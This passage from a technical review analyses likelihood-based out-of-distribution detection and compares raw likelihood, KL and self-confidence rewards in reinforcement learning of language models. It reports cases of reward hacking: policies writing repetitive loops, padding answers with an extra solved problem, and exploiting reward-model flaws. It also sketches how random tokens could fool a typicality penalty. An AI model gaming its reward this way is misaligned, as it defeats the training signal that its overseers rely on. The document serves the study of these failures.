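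Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a region of images can have a high density but a tiny probability. Images tend to lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. The local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which an image can vary while staying near the surface. Simple images have fewer such directions, so their probability is concentrated in a smaller volume and the density there can be very high.

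As a rough example, suppose the model allows a standard deviation of 1 in the directions where an image can vary and 0.01 in all others. Each thin direction multiplies the density by 100, which adds 4.6 nats to the log-density. If one kind of image has 700 more thin directions than another, it gains about 3,200 nats, so it can have a higher density even if the model gives it an astronomically small share of the probability. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) gives a similar account, in which directions with low variance dominate a flow's likelihood. As a remedy, Kamkari and colleagues combine the likelihood with an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension and classify an image as unfamiliar if its likelihood is high and its dimension is low.

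### Work from 2025 and 2026

*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) again finds that Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. It reports that the effect is especially strong when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones.

Better models don't seem to solve this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) made a Gaussian model steadily worse by replacing its covariance with a trivial one, and the model's detection of unfamiliar images improved throughout. Across flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, model quality was not strongly associated with how well the flows detected CIFAR-10. A diffusion transformer, a much more modern image model, could also "fail catastrophically". The paper concludes that generative models are not a principled solution.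 Serrà and colleagues had found that a larger Glow model improved detection of SVHN from 0.765 to 0.950, but that was after the complexity correction.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, are more optimistic. They argue that likelihood is not inherently flawed and that the problem is computing it on pixels. They ran images through a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of learned features, and computed the likelihood of those features with a diffusion model. This method detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best existing methods. The choice of representation matters a lot, as one would expect from the coordinate argument, and much of the knowledge of what makes images different presumably comes from the encoder.

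*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) also uses information from outside the flow. It perturbs each image before the flow scores it, and perturbs more strongly the less the image resembles a stored set of familiar ones. Familiar images then score as more likely than unfamiliar ones, even when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image. In that case the flow has no image content to use, so the ordering must come from the comparison with the stored images.

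*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) works with pixels and reports significant gains from applying the typicality test to single images. But its unfamiliar images were house numbers and very simple synthetic images, which are the easiest cases for a two-sided test.

*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on tables of numbers rarely assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data. In Choi and colleagues' tests on credit card data, for example, a single VAE trained only on normal transactions detected fraud with an AUROC of 0.946, and WAIC improved this only to 0.947.

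### What carries over to text

The coordinate argument doesn't apply to text. Text is discrete, so a language model gives each string a probability that doesn't change if the strings are relabelled. Coordinates can't be the whole explanation for images, because the PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues trained in 2018 also assigns probabilities to a fixed set of pixel values, as a language model does to tokens, and it still gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. The average log-likelihood per token does have a weaker version of the problem, because the number of tokens in a text depends on how the tokeniser splits it.

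The complexity argument does apply to text. Serrà and colleagues expect that a lossless text compressor would work in place of an image format. In the earlier example, the negative log-likelihood was 600 nats (866 bits) for 200 tokens of ordinary text and 63.6 nats (92 bits) for ten copies of a sentence. Suppose a general-purpose compressor needs 3,000 bits for the ordinary text and 700 for the copies. Subtracting these sizes gives scores of about −2,130 and −610, and the repeated text correctly gets the higher, more unfamiliar score. An empty reply would also stand out, with a score above zero, because its negative log-likelihood under LLaMA-7B is typically 9.1 nats (13 bits) and the compressor needs almost no bits for it.

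Template text would pass undetected. A stock reply of 200 tokens, with an average log-probability of −0.3 nats per token, takes only 87 bits to encode with the language model, but about 3,000 bits with a compressor that has no prior information about the template. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a score of about −2,910, so the reply would look more familiar than ordinary text. Replacing the compressor with a background language model that also gives the template high probability, as in the likelihood ratios that researchers have tried on text, could offset this effect.

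The typical-set argument also applies to text, and a two-sided penalty would at least stop rewarding repetitive text for being extremely probable. But its target would have to vary with the prompt and the length of the answer, like the cutoff in selective sampling. The typicality test also needed batches of images to work well, whereas a penalty scores each answer separately.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that the image experiments don't have, because a policy, unlike a set of house-number images, changes in response to the detector. If the penalty favours answers with a log-likelihood near −600 nats, the policy could write the looping text and add about 50 random tokens. Each random token would lower the log-likelihood by roughly 10.8 nats, as much as a uniform choice from a vocabulary of 50,000, which would bring the total close to −600.

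## Raw likelihood and KL penalties compared in a worked example

The best policy under a raw likelihood penalty, which adds log-likelihood to the reward, writes the same text every time. Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward instead makes the best policy a reweighted version of the base model.

### The best policy under a raw likelihood penalty

For a given prompt, the raw penalty gives every possible answer a fixed score:

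$$s(y) = r(x,y) + \alpha \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

The objective is the average of these scores over the policy's answers. The average can't be higher than the highest score, so the best policy gives all its probability to the answer with that score. If several answers tie for the highest score, any split of probability among them is equally good. Using the average log-likelihood per token changes the scores but not this conclusion.

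Korbak and colleagues prove that a policy trained on reward alone ends up writing only the highest-scoring text, and they call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from poor exploration, because it would happen even if the policy had tried every possible text. They also cite reports of less fluent and less varied output in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. Adding a likelihood term doesn't prevent the collapse, since it only changes which text scores highest.

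Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to keep a full distribution, though they accept there is a case that a translator or summariser needs only one good output. The distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and a model's single most likely output is often poor, as Eikema and Aziz found in translation.

Jaques and colleagues ran into this problem with their melody network. The version that added the log-probability to the reward learned a deterministic policy, which would always choose the same next note after the same notes. They considered this unsuitable for generating sequences, so after training they turned the network's estimates of each note's value into probabilities and sampled from those. The variety in the melodies therefore comes from the sampling step and not from the objective.

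### The best policy under a KL penalty

The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple formula, which Tan and colleagues also relied on:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies each text's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and dividing by $Z$ makes the results add up to 1. The derivation in Lambert's *Regularization* shows why this policy is the best one. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging it gives

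$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the $\log p_0$ terms and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy does not affect $Z$, and the KL divergence on the right is lowest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

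Splitting the KL penalty into its two parts shows how it differs from the raw one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r + \beta \log p_0\big] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi]$$

The first term on the right is the raw objective with $\alpha = \beta$, and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. Jaques and colleagues point out that with this extra term, the optimal policy is no longer deterministic. A policy that always writes the same text has an entropy of zero, while one that spreads its probability evenly over a million texts has an entropy of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats.

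Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence from the reward, and the best policy as the posterior. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With a smaller $\beta$, the same difference in reward counts as stronger evidence.

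The Bayesian reading distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the target in training, and better training can fix only the second problem. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in another group's experiments.

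### One prompt with four kinds of reply

The following constructed case applies both formulas to a single prompt:

- A stock reply has a base probability of 0.01 and a learned reward of 0.5.
- A million good replies share a probability of 0.79 equally, and each has a reward of 1.
- One string that exploits a flaw in the reward model has a log-likelihood of −40 nats and a reward of 2.
- The remaining text has a total probability of 0.20 and a reward of 0. None of these texts is individually more probable than the stock reply.

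Each good reply has a probability of 0.00000079, or a log-likelihood of −14.05 nats. The stock reply's log-likelihood is −4.61 nats. The table gives each reply's score under the raw penalty at three weights.

| Reply | Reward | Log-likelihood (nats) | Score at α = 0.03 | Score at α = 0.045 | Score at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting string | 2 | −40 | **0.80** | 0.20 | −2.00 |
| One good reply | 1 | −14.05 | 0.58 | **0.37** | −0.41 |
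| Stock reply | 0.5 | −4.61 | 0.36 | 0.29 | **0.04** |

A good reply scores highest only when the penalty weight is between 1/25.95 (about 0.039) and 0.5/9.45 (about 0.053). A weaker penalty gives the exploiting string the highest score, and a stronger one gives it to the stock reply.

The range of weights that works can also disappear. If more good replies share the same total probability of 0.79, each one becomes less probable and its score falls, although the model is just as likely to write a good reply. With more than about 10.5 million good replies, no weight makes one of them the best text. This is usual for answers of a paragraph or more, since there are far more than ten million reasonable ways to write a paragraph.

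The KL penalty adds up the probability of the good replies. At a weight of 0.1, the formula multiplies the base probability of each reply by $e^{10r}$:

- The stock reply gets 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.5.
- The good replies together get 0.79 × e¹⁰, or about 17,401.
- The exploiting string gets e⁻⁴⁰ × e²⁰, or about 0.000000002.
- The remaining text gets 0.20.

These add up to about 17,403, so the good replies have 99.99% of the policy's probability. The stock reply has less than 0.01%, and the exploiting string has about one part in 10¹³. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is only 0.24 nats, because the base model already writes a good reply 79% of the time.

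The entropy term accounts for the difference. At a weight of 0.1, a single good reply scores −0.41 and the stock reply scores 0.04. But a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all the good replies gets a further 0.1 × 13.8 = 1.38 points for its entropy, for a total of about 0.98. The number of good replies no longer matters, because making them ten times as numerous raises the entropy by exactly as much as it lowers the log-likelihood. Under a KL penalty, good replies can therefore outscore the stock reply if their total probability is high, even when no single one is probable enough to do so under a raw likelihood penalty.

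### An overrated stock reply

Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the stock reply a reward of 2 instead of 0.5. Everything else stays the same, including the KL penalty's weight of 0.1. The stock reply's share before rescaling becomes 0.01 × e²⁰, or about 4.85 million, compared with 17,401 for all the good replies combined.

| Reply | Base model | KL-penalised policy, stock reply's reward 0.5 | KL-penalised policy, stock reply's reward 2 |
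|---|---|---|---|
| Stock reply | 0.01 | 0.00009 | 0.9964 |
| Good replies, total | 0.79 | 0.9999 | 0.0036 |
| Exploiting string | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Remaining text, total | 0.20 | 0.00001 | 0.00000004 |

The policy now writes the stock reply 99.6% of the time. If the stock reply's true quality is 0.5, the policy's average quality is about 0.50. The untrained base model's average was about 0.80, so training has made the answers worse.

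This policy's KL divergence from the base model is only 4.57 nats, which lowers its reward by 0.46 points at this penalty weight. If a policy always writes the same text, its KL divergence equals that text's negative log-likelihood under the base model, so repeating a text with a probability of 1 in 100 can never add more than 4.61 nats. The divergence would be 14 nats for always writing the same good reply and 40 for always writing the exploiting string. A KL budget of 5 nats would therefore allow the stock reply but rule out the other two, and a trained agent has exploited a KL budget in a similar way.

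Lambert explains that the usual KL penalty, called the reverse KL, averages over the policy's own answers, so the policy can concentrate on one part of what the base model writes and ignore the rest. The forward KL averages over the base model's answers instead. It would be infinite for a policy that wrote only the stock reply, because that policy gives zero probability to nearly everything the base model writes.

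The stock reply draws level with all the good replies together when its learned reward is

$$r = 1 + \beta \ln \frac{0.79}{0.01} = 1 + 0.1 \times 4.37 \approx 1.44$$

Each additional 0.1 points of reward multiplies the odds by e. The policy gives the stock reply a probability of about 9% at a reward of 1.2 and about 84% at 1.6. The exploiting string would need a reward of about 4.98 to become equally probable. The KL penalty therefore protects well against reward errors on text the base model would almost never write, but it barely resists them on text that is already probable. It also removes the pull toward the mode.

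In the Bayesian reading, the prior odds are 79 to 1 in favour of a good reply. The mistaken reward counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1 for the stock reply, so the posterior odds are about 279 to 1 in its favour.

A larger weight would weaken both this false evidence and the correct rewards. At a weight of 1, the overrated stock reply gets only 3% of the probability, but the worthless remaining text keeps about 8%. The raw penalty would not help either, because the stock reply now has the highest reward and the highest likelihood, so it scores best at any weight.

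Changing the reference model can help more. If the reference gave the stock reply a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.01, the break-even reward would rise from 1.44 to about 2.13, and the overrated reply would get about 22% of the probability. Lambert says the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model. That may not be the best choice for avoiding stock replies, since instruction tuning could make some polite templates more probable even if it makes empty replies less probable.

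Korbak and colleagues also describe another target for yes-or-no requirements, such as never cursing. It removes every text that breaks the rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If a filter accepted the good replies and mistakenly accepted the stock reply too, the stock reply's share would rise only from 1% to 1.25%. A filter's mistake does less harm here because every accepted text gets the same boost, but for the same reason a filter can't favour an excellent reply over an acceptable one.

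### Evidence that learned rewards overrate repetition

The example assumes that a reward model makes a large error on text to which the base model already assigns high probability. The best evidence that this happens comes from process reward models, which score each step of a solution, not just the final answer. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, against two existing process reward models. PRM predicts whether each step is correct, and PQM is trained to rank steps against each other.

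With both, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The policy's answers became very long and repetitive, which the team measured with a repeat score. For phrases of $n$ words, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of different phrases}}{\text{total number of phrases}}$$

and the team used the higher of the values for two-word and three-word phrases. Under both reward models, the score came close to its maximum of 1.

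When asked for the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence, the policy set up the right formula, made a mistake at the end, repeated the heading "Sum of the first 9 terms", and then wrote line after line of "Let" and "Let9". On a question about what the residents of a town own, it stopped working on the problem and repeatedly wrote an instruction about a function that wasn't in the question.

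The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four sets of mathematics problems. CRM is the paper's proposed reward model, and the last row gives results for training that only checks the final answer against the known answer.

| Reward in training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM | 71.6 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 34.3 | 13.3 | 52.5 |
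| CRM | 77.8 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 67.5 |
| Check of the final answer | 76.2 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 62.5 |

The AIME results exaggerate the gap, because AIME has only 30 problems and a score of 43.3% is 13 correct answers. Combining CRM with a check of the final answer lowered the AIME score to 33.3%, which suggests how noisy that score is. The differences on MATH500, which has 500 problems, are smaller but more reliable.

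PRM judges each step more or less in isolation, so a policy can get a good score each time it repeats the same step. CRM estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ goes wrong given that all the earlier steps were correct, and gives the step a reward of $\log(1 - h_t)$. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct. Each reward is at most zero, so an extra step can't raise the total.

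However, rewards that are never positive aren't enough. When the team used the logarithms of the PRM and PQM scores as rewards, the answers became very short, and accuracy on MATH500 was 71.4% with either score. A summed log-likelihood has the same bias toward short text. But answers also became very short when the team rewarded each step with $1 - h_t$, which is positive, so the sign of the rewards doesn't fully explain the length.

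All of these runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. In the earlier illustration, ten copies of a 20-token sentence had a log-likelihood of −63.6 nats, so a policy that always wrote them would lose only about 0.06 points at this weight, which a few extra steps with good scores could easily make up for. The paper reports only one KL weight and doesn't give the probability of the repetitive answers under the reference model. It therefore shows that the reward models overrated repetition and that a weak KL penalty didn't prevent the damage, but not how well a stronger penalty would have worked.

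In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trace much of the problem to adding up step rewards. In their experiments, training on the sum collapsed from the beginning because the policy learned to write opening steps that discuss the problem without ever solving it. They replaced the sum with the lowest step reward, which extra steps can't raise. This matched the results of training on checked final answers in about a third as many training steps. However, they also list answers with only one step, or none, among the ways that policies exploited process rewards.

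Cheng and colleagues found that some long, highly repetitive samples passed a check of the final answer, and that training on these samples could make the model collapse within five updates. The check covers only the final answer, so a sample can pass even if the rest of its text is useless.

Language models used as judges can also reward repetitive text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques of answers and rewarded it when a judge model found them similar to critiques written by people. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and this reward rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The remedy was to instruct the judge to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques.

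The effect is smaller in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a judge that follows a written list of criteria. The model's repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after this training. With the paper's own method, which compares answers in pairs and uses a curriculum, it fell to 7.52, so training against a judge doesn't always increase repetition. Rewards based on the model's own confidence can favour repetition even without a judge, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*

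## Reinforcement learning with the model's own confidence as the reward

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models with a measure of the model's own confidence as the only reward. They hope to teach reasoning on problems without an answer key, assuming that a model is more often right when it is confident. Some of these rewards are log-likelihoods, so these experiments are the closest large-scale test of what happens when reinforcement learning optimises likelihood.

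These methods differ from a likelihood penalty mainly in that they score each answer with the policy $\pi$, which changes with every update, rather than with a frozen base model $p_0$. If training starts from the base model, the two scores agree at the first update. Later, the policy can raise its reward by becoming more confident in answers it already writes, which would not raise the reward under a frozen model.

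Rewarding a policy's own log-likelihood penalises its entropy, because the log-likelihood averages $-H(\pi)$. It should therefore narrow the policy faster than a KL penalty, which rewards entropy, or a raw likelihood penalty, which has no entropy term.

These experiments also have no reward model to penalize degenerate text. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence, and a model's confidence in its own answers adds no such evidence.

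### Five rewards on one model

He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a base model with 1.7 billion parameters, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. They trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, here eight, and the algorithm turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

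Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a group with rewards of −0.50, −0.51 and −0.52 gets the same advantages as one with −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. If confidence is the only reward, giving it a small weight therefore doesn't change the advantages.

In the table, $\pi_t$ is the policy's distribution over the next token at step $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

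| Reward | Formula | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t(y_t)$ | Answers became very short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Answers became repetitive |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\pi_t)$ | Answers became repetitive |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ | Accuracy declined slowly |
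| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer is the most common in the group, otherwise 0 | Accuracy declined slowly |

Despite its name, the trajectory-level entropy reward is just the average log-likelihood, with the policy in place of the base model.

The probability reward favours short answers because of the same bias that makes translation models favour an empty sentence. He and colleagues expect that averaging over tokens would reduce this bias, but the two entropy rewards are already averaged this way, and they led to repetition.

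Repeating text in a loop raises its average log-likelihood, just as predictable padding does for length-normalised translations. Token-level entropy has the same weakness as a measure of confidence, because it is low wherever the next token is predictable. If one token has a probability of 0.98 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.02, the entropy is about 0.1 nats, compared with 2.3 nats when ten tokens are equally likely.

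Self-certainty, the reward proposed in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \parallel \pi_t) = -\log |V| - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \log \pi_t(v)$$

Every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$ counts equally, so the score depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to the thousands of unsuitable tokens. Suppose the model gives one token in a 50,000-token vocabulary a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly. The self-certainty at that position is about 2.3 nats. If ten tokens share the 0.9 equally instead, self-certainty is still about 2.3 nats, although the entropy rises from 1.4 to 3.5 nats. A text can therefore score well without being predictable word by word, which may explain why self-certainty led to loops less quickly. He and colleagues say only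 that self-certainty is less aggressive than maximising probability directly.

The majority-voting reward doesn't depend on a text's wording, so a repetitive loop gets no extra reward for being predictable. He et al. prove that, if the most common answer stays the same throughout training, the policy converges to the base model restricted to texts that end in that answer. The wording can stay varied, but the final answer becomes fixed even if it is wrong. In a check on four problems, the majority answer's probability rose from 11–22% after five steps to over 98% after fifty.

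### Early gains and later collapse

Early in training, a majority-voting reward matched or exceeded training with an answer key on three sets of competition problems. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the number of answers per problem and the KL penalty, but performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, accuracy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

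They conclude that the limit may be fundamental. The long run used only one small model, but Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable well before the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart.

The main runs had no KL penalty. Adding one with a weight of 0.005 to majority voting gave small early gains, made training more erratic and delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Among the other rewards, it prevented collapse only for self-certainty and otherwise had little effect. He and colleagues explain that the reward pushes the policy to narrow while the penalty pulls it back toward the base model, so training oscillates between the two.

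The average log-likelihood reward shows how large the weight would need to be. If all answers have $T$ tokens, this reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ equals

$$\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log p_0(y \mid x)\big] + \Big(\beta - \frac{1}{T}\Big) H(\pi)$$

The objective favours a varied policy only if $\beta$ is greater than $1/T$, where $T$ is the answer length in tokens. A weight of 0.005 should therefore be enough for answers longer than 200 tokens, which covers most worked solutions. GRPO probably undoes this by dividing the reward by the group's standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.05, the reward is multiplied by twenty, and the penalty is enough only for answers longer than 4,000 tokens. As the answers in a group become more alike, the deviation shrinks and the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward.

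### Total, average and frozen scores

Zhao and colleagues also tested log-likelihood itself as the reward, using both the total and the average. With the total, Qwen2.5-3B's answers quickly became much shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply. With the average, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote longer and longer answers until training became unstable. The formulas predict both failures, but the tests used different models, so they don't show which form is worse.

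Token-level entropy did worst on the smaller model, which already repeated itself before training. After a few updates, the model wrote the same character for every prompt. On the 3-billion-parameter model, entropy and self-certainty reached similar accuracy at first, but over two passes through the data, accuracy declined steadily with entropy but stayed stable with self-certainty.

Another of their experiments comes closest to a likelihood penalty, because a frozen base model gave the score. Around the 100th update, the policy learned to append an extra solved problem to its answer. Its answers suddenly became much longer, and its accuracy collapsed. An easy solved problem contains many tokens that the base model predicts confidently, so adding one presumably raised the average confidence. The added text was neither a loop nor a stock phrase, and a filter for repetition would probably have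 missed it.

Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploitation when the policy being trained gave the score instead, and they conclude that an evolving scorer prevents it. That conclusion is too strong, because their main runs on the smaller models lasted only 58 updates, about one pass through 7,500 problems. When another group later trained the same models with the same reward, accuracy peaked at 40 to 60 updates and then fell to almost zero.

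The frozen-scorer experiment is also not a full test of a likelihood penalty, because it used self-certainty instead of likelihood and had no other reward to oppose the padding. A reward model might have given a lower score to responses with the irrelevant extra problem, and the result would then have depended on how the two rewards were weighted.

Zhao and colleagues found that the KL penalty mattered more for new tasks than for the training task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with four penalty weights and also tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

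| KL weight | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.8% | 8.1% |
| 0.0001 | 61.6% | 9.0% |
| 0.005 | 61.2% | 15.3% |
| 0.01 | 61.8% | 13.0% |

The untrained model scored 54.4% and 9.3%. A moderate penalty thus seems to preserve abilities that the training doesn't exercise. But these are short runs, and whether the penalty affects a later collapse is a separate question.

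### Shorter answers in programming

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied four confidence rewards to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on 6,753 programming problems, without a KL penalty. Three of the rewards were self-certainty and the two entropy rewards. The fourth, probability disparity, is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each step.

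Under all four rewards, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, although padding might have been expected because the rewards are averages over tokens. In a comparison run that rewarded programs for passing tests, answers still had about 5,300 tokens. The repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, against 0.002 in the comparison run. Jin and colleagues call the repetition severe, but a ratio of 0.03 is still low, and the loss of length was the more striking change.

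The authors say that shorter responses get higher certainty scores regardless of how hard the problem is. The formula alone doesn't imply this, because a policy can raise an average either by adding confident tokens or by removing uncertain ones. Suppose an answer has 6,000 tokens of exploratory reasoning at −1.2 nats each and 1,000 tokens of finished code at −0.2. Its average is about −1.06, and dropping the reasoning raises it to −0.2. The answers also started close to the limit of 8,192 tokens, which left little room to add confident tokens.

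Other measurements fit this explanation. The average uncertainty per generated token fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 nats, and words typical of reasoning became less than half as frequent. A length-normalised penalty could therefore discourage a model from thinking through a problem, because hesitations and changes of direction are hard to predict.

The early gains appeared in programming too. On LiveCodeBench, training with token-level entropy as the reward reached 16.6% at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that test-based training reached at step 100, but its score then levelled off or declined. With self-certainty as the reward, the score had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

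### Templates and a combined reward

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained with the self-certainty reward for longer. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average entropy per token fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats within 60 steps, and answers shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. The model gave nearly the same template answer to every question.

The scorer changes during training, which is probably part of the cause. As the policy writes a template more often, it becomes more confident in each token, which raises the template's score further. A frozen base model would give the template the same score throughout training, so it would reward only templates that were probable from the start, as "Thank you for your question" might be.

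Joarder and colleagues also tested a softer form of voting, in which each response's reward is the share of its group that reached the same final answer. It failed in the opposite way. Responses became longer and more varied in wording, but their final answers converged on the same few. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, reached 75.0% at step 60, then fell from 71.8% at step 120 to zero at step 140. Because this reward depends only on agreement between final answers, it does not encourage sensible reasoning. Self-certainty does not encourage plausible answers.

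Their remedy is to use both rewards together. They normalise each reward separately within the group and then average the results:

$$A_i = 0.5 \, \hat{R}_{\text{vote}}(i) + 0.5 \, \hat{R}_{\text{certainty}}(i)$$

Separate normalisation matters because self-certainty has a much larger scale than the vote. When the team added the rewards before normalising them, self-certainty outweighed the vote. With the combined reward, GSM8K accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% until step 200, but fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

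Another method, KL-Cov, addresses this late collapse. For each token in a training batch, it subtracts the batch averages from the token's log-probability and its answer's advantage, then multiplies the two results. A high product usually means that the token is already probable and that training is about to make it more probable. For the 2% of tokens with the highest products, the method penalises any change in log-probability since the policy wrote the answers. This limits how fast those tokens' probabilities change, but doesn't keep them close to the base model's.

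The table gives the share of each method's best GSM8K accuracy that remained at the end of training.

| Model | Last step | Answer key | Self-certainty | Combined reward with KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 99.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 99.0% | 80.9% | 97.8% |

The last row is consistent with the slow decline that He and colleagues saw on the same model, so how quickly self-certainty fails depends heavily on the starting model. All these runs also had an ordinary KL penalty against a frozen reference model, with a weight of 0.005, but it did not stop self-certainty from failing on the Qwen2.5 models.

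The remedy looks promising, but each result comes from a single run, and 340 steps is well short of the 1,000 at which He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed. KL-Cov also worked about equally well with weights from 0.0005 to 0.1, which is convenient but surprising if preventing the collapse depends on the size of the penalty. Repeated runs might show that some of the benefit is due to chance. Voting also needs final answers that a program can compare, so it would be difficult to apply to a question such as why bread dough rises, where two good answers can share hardly any words.

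### When confidence is a useful reward

Zhao and colleagues found that correct answers to MATH500 problems had significantly higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, whether the model had been trained on self-certainty or with an answer key. After ten updates, training on self-certainty had raised Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K accuracy from 67.3% to 81.1%, compared with 75.8% for training with an answer key. By the end of training, the answer key had given higher accuracy, 82.6% against 79.2%.

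Training a model on its own confidence first might also prepare it for ordinary training. In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues found that one pass with self-certainty followed by one pass with an answer key gave 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with the answer key. Jin and colleagues found no significant benefit from the same approach in programming.

To see how the early gains arise, He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-likelihood as the reward. The greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, training made the model surer of the answer it already preferred. More confidence helps wherever the model already leans toward the right answer. The effect of training also carried over to other problems. When they trained on six problems where the highest-scoring answer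 was mostly wrong, the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not seen.

The amount of training data also affects stability. With majority voting and 600 updates in every run, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. He et al. suggest that a small training set changes the policy only locally. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model was about half as large after training on 32 problems as after training on 512.

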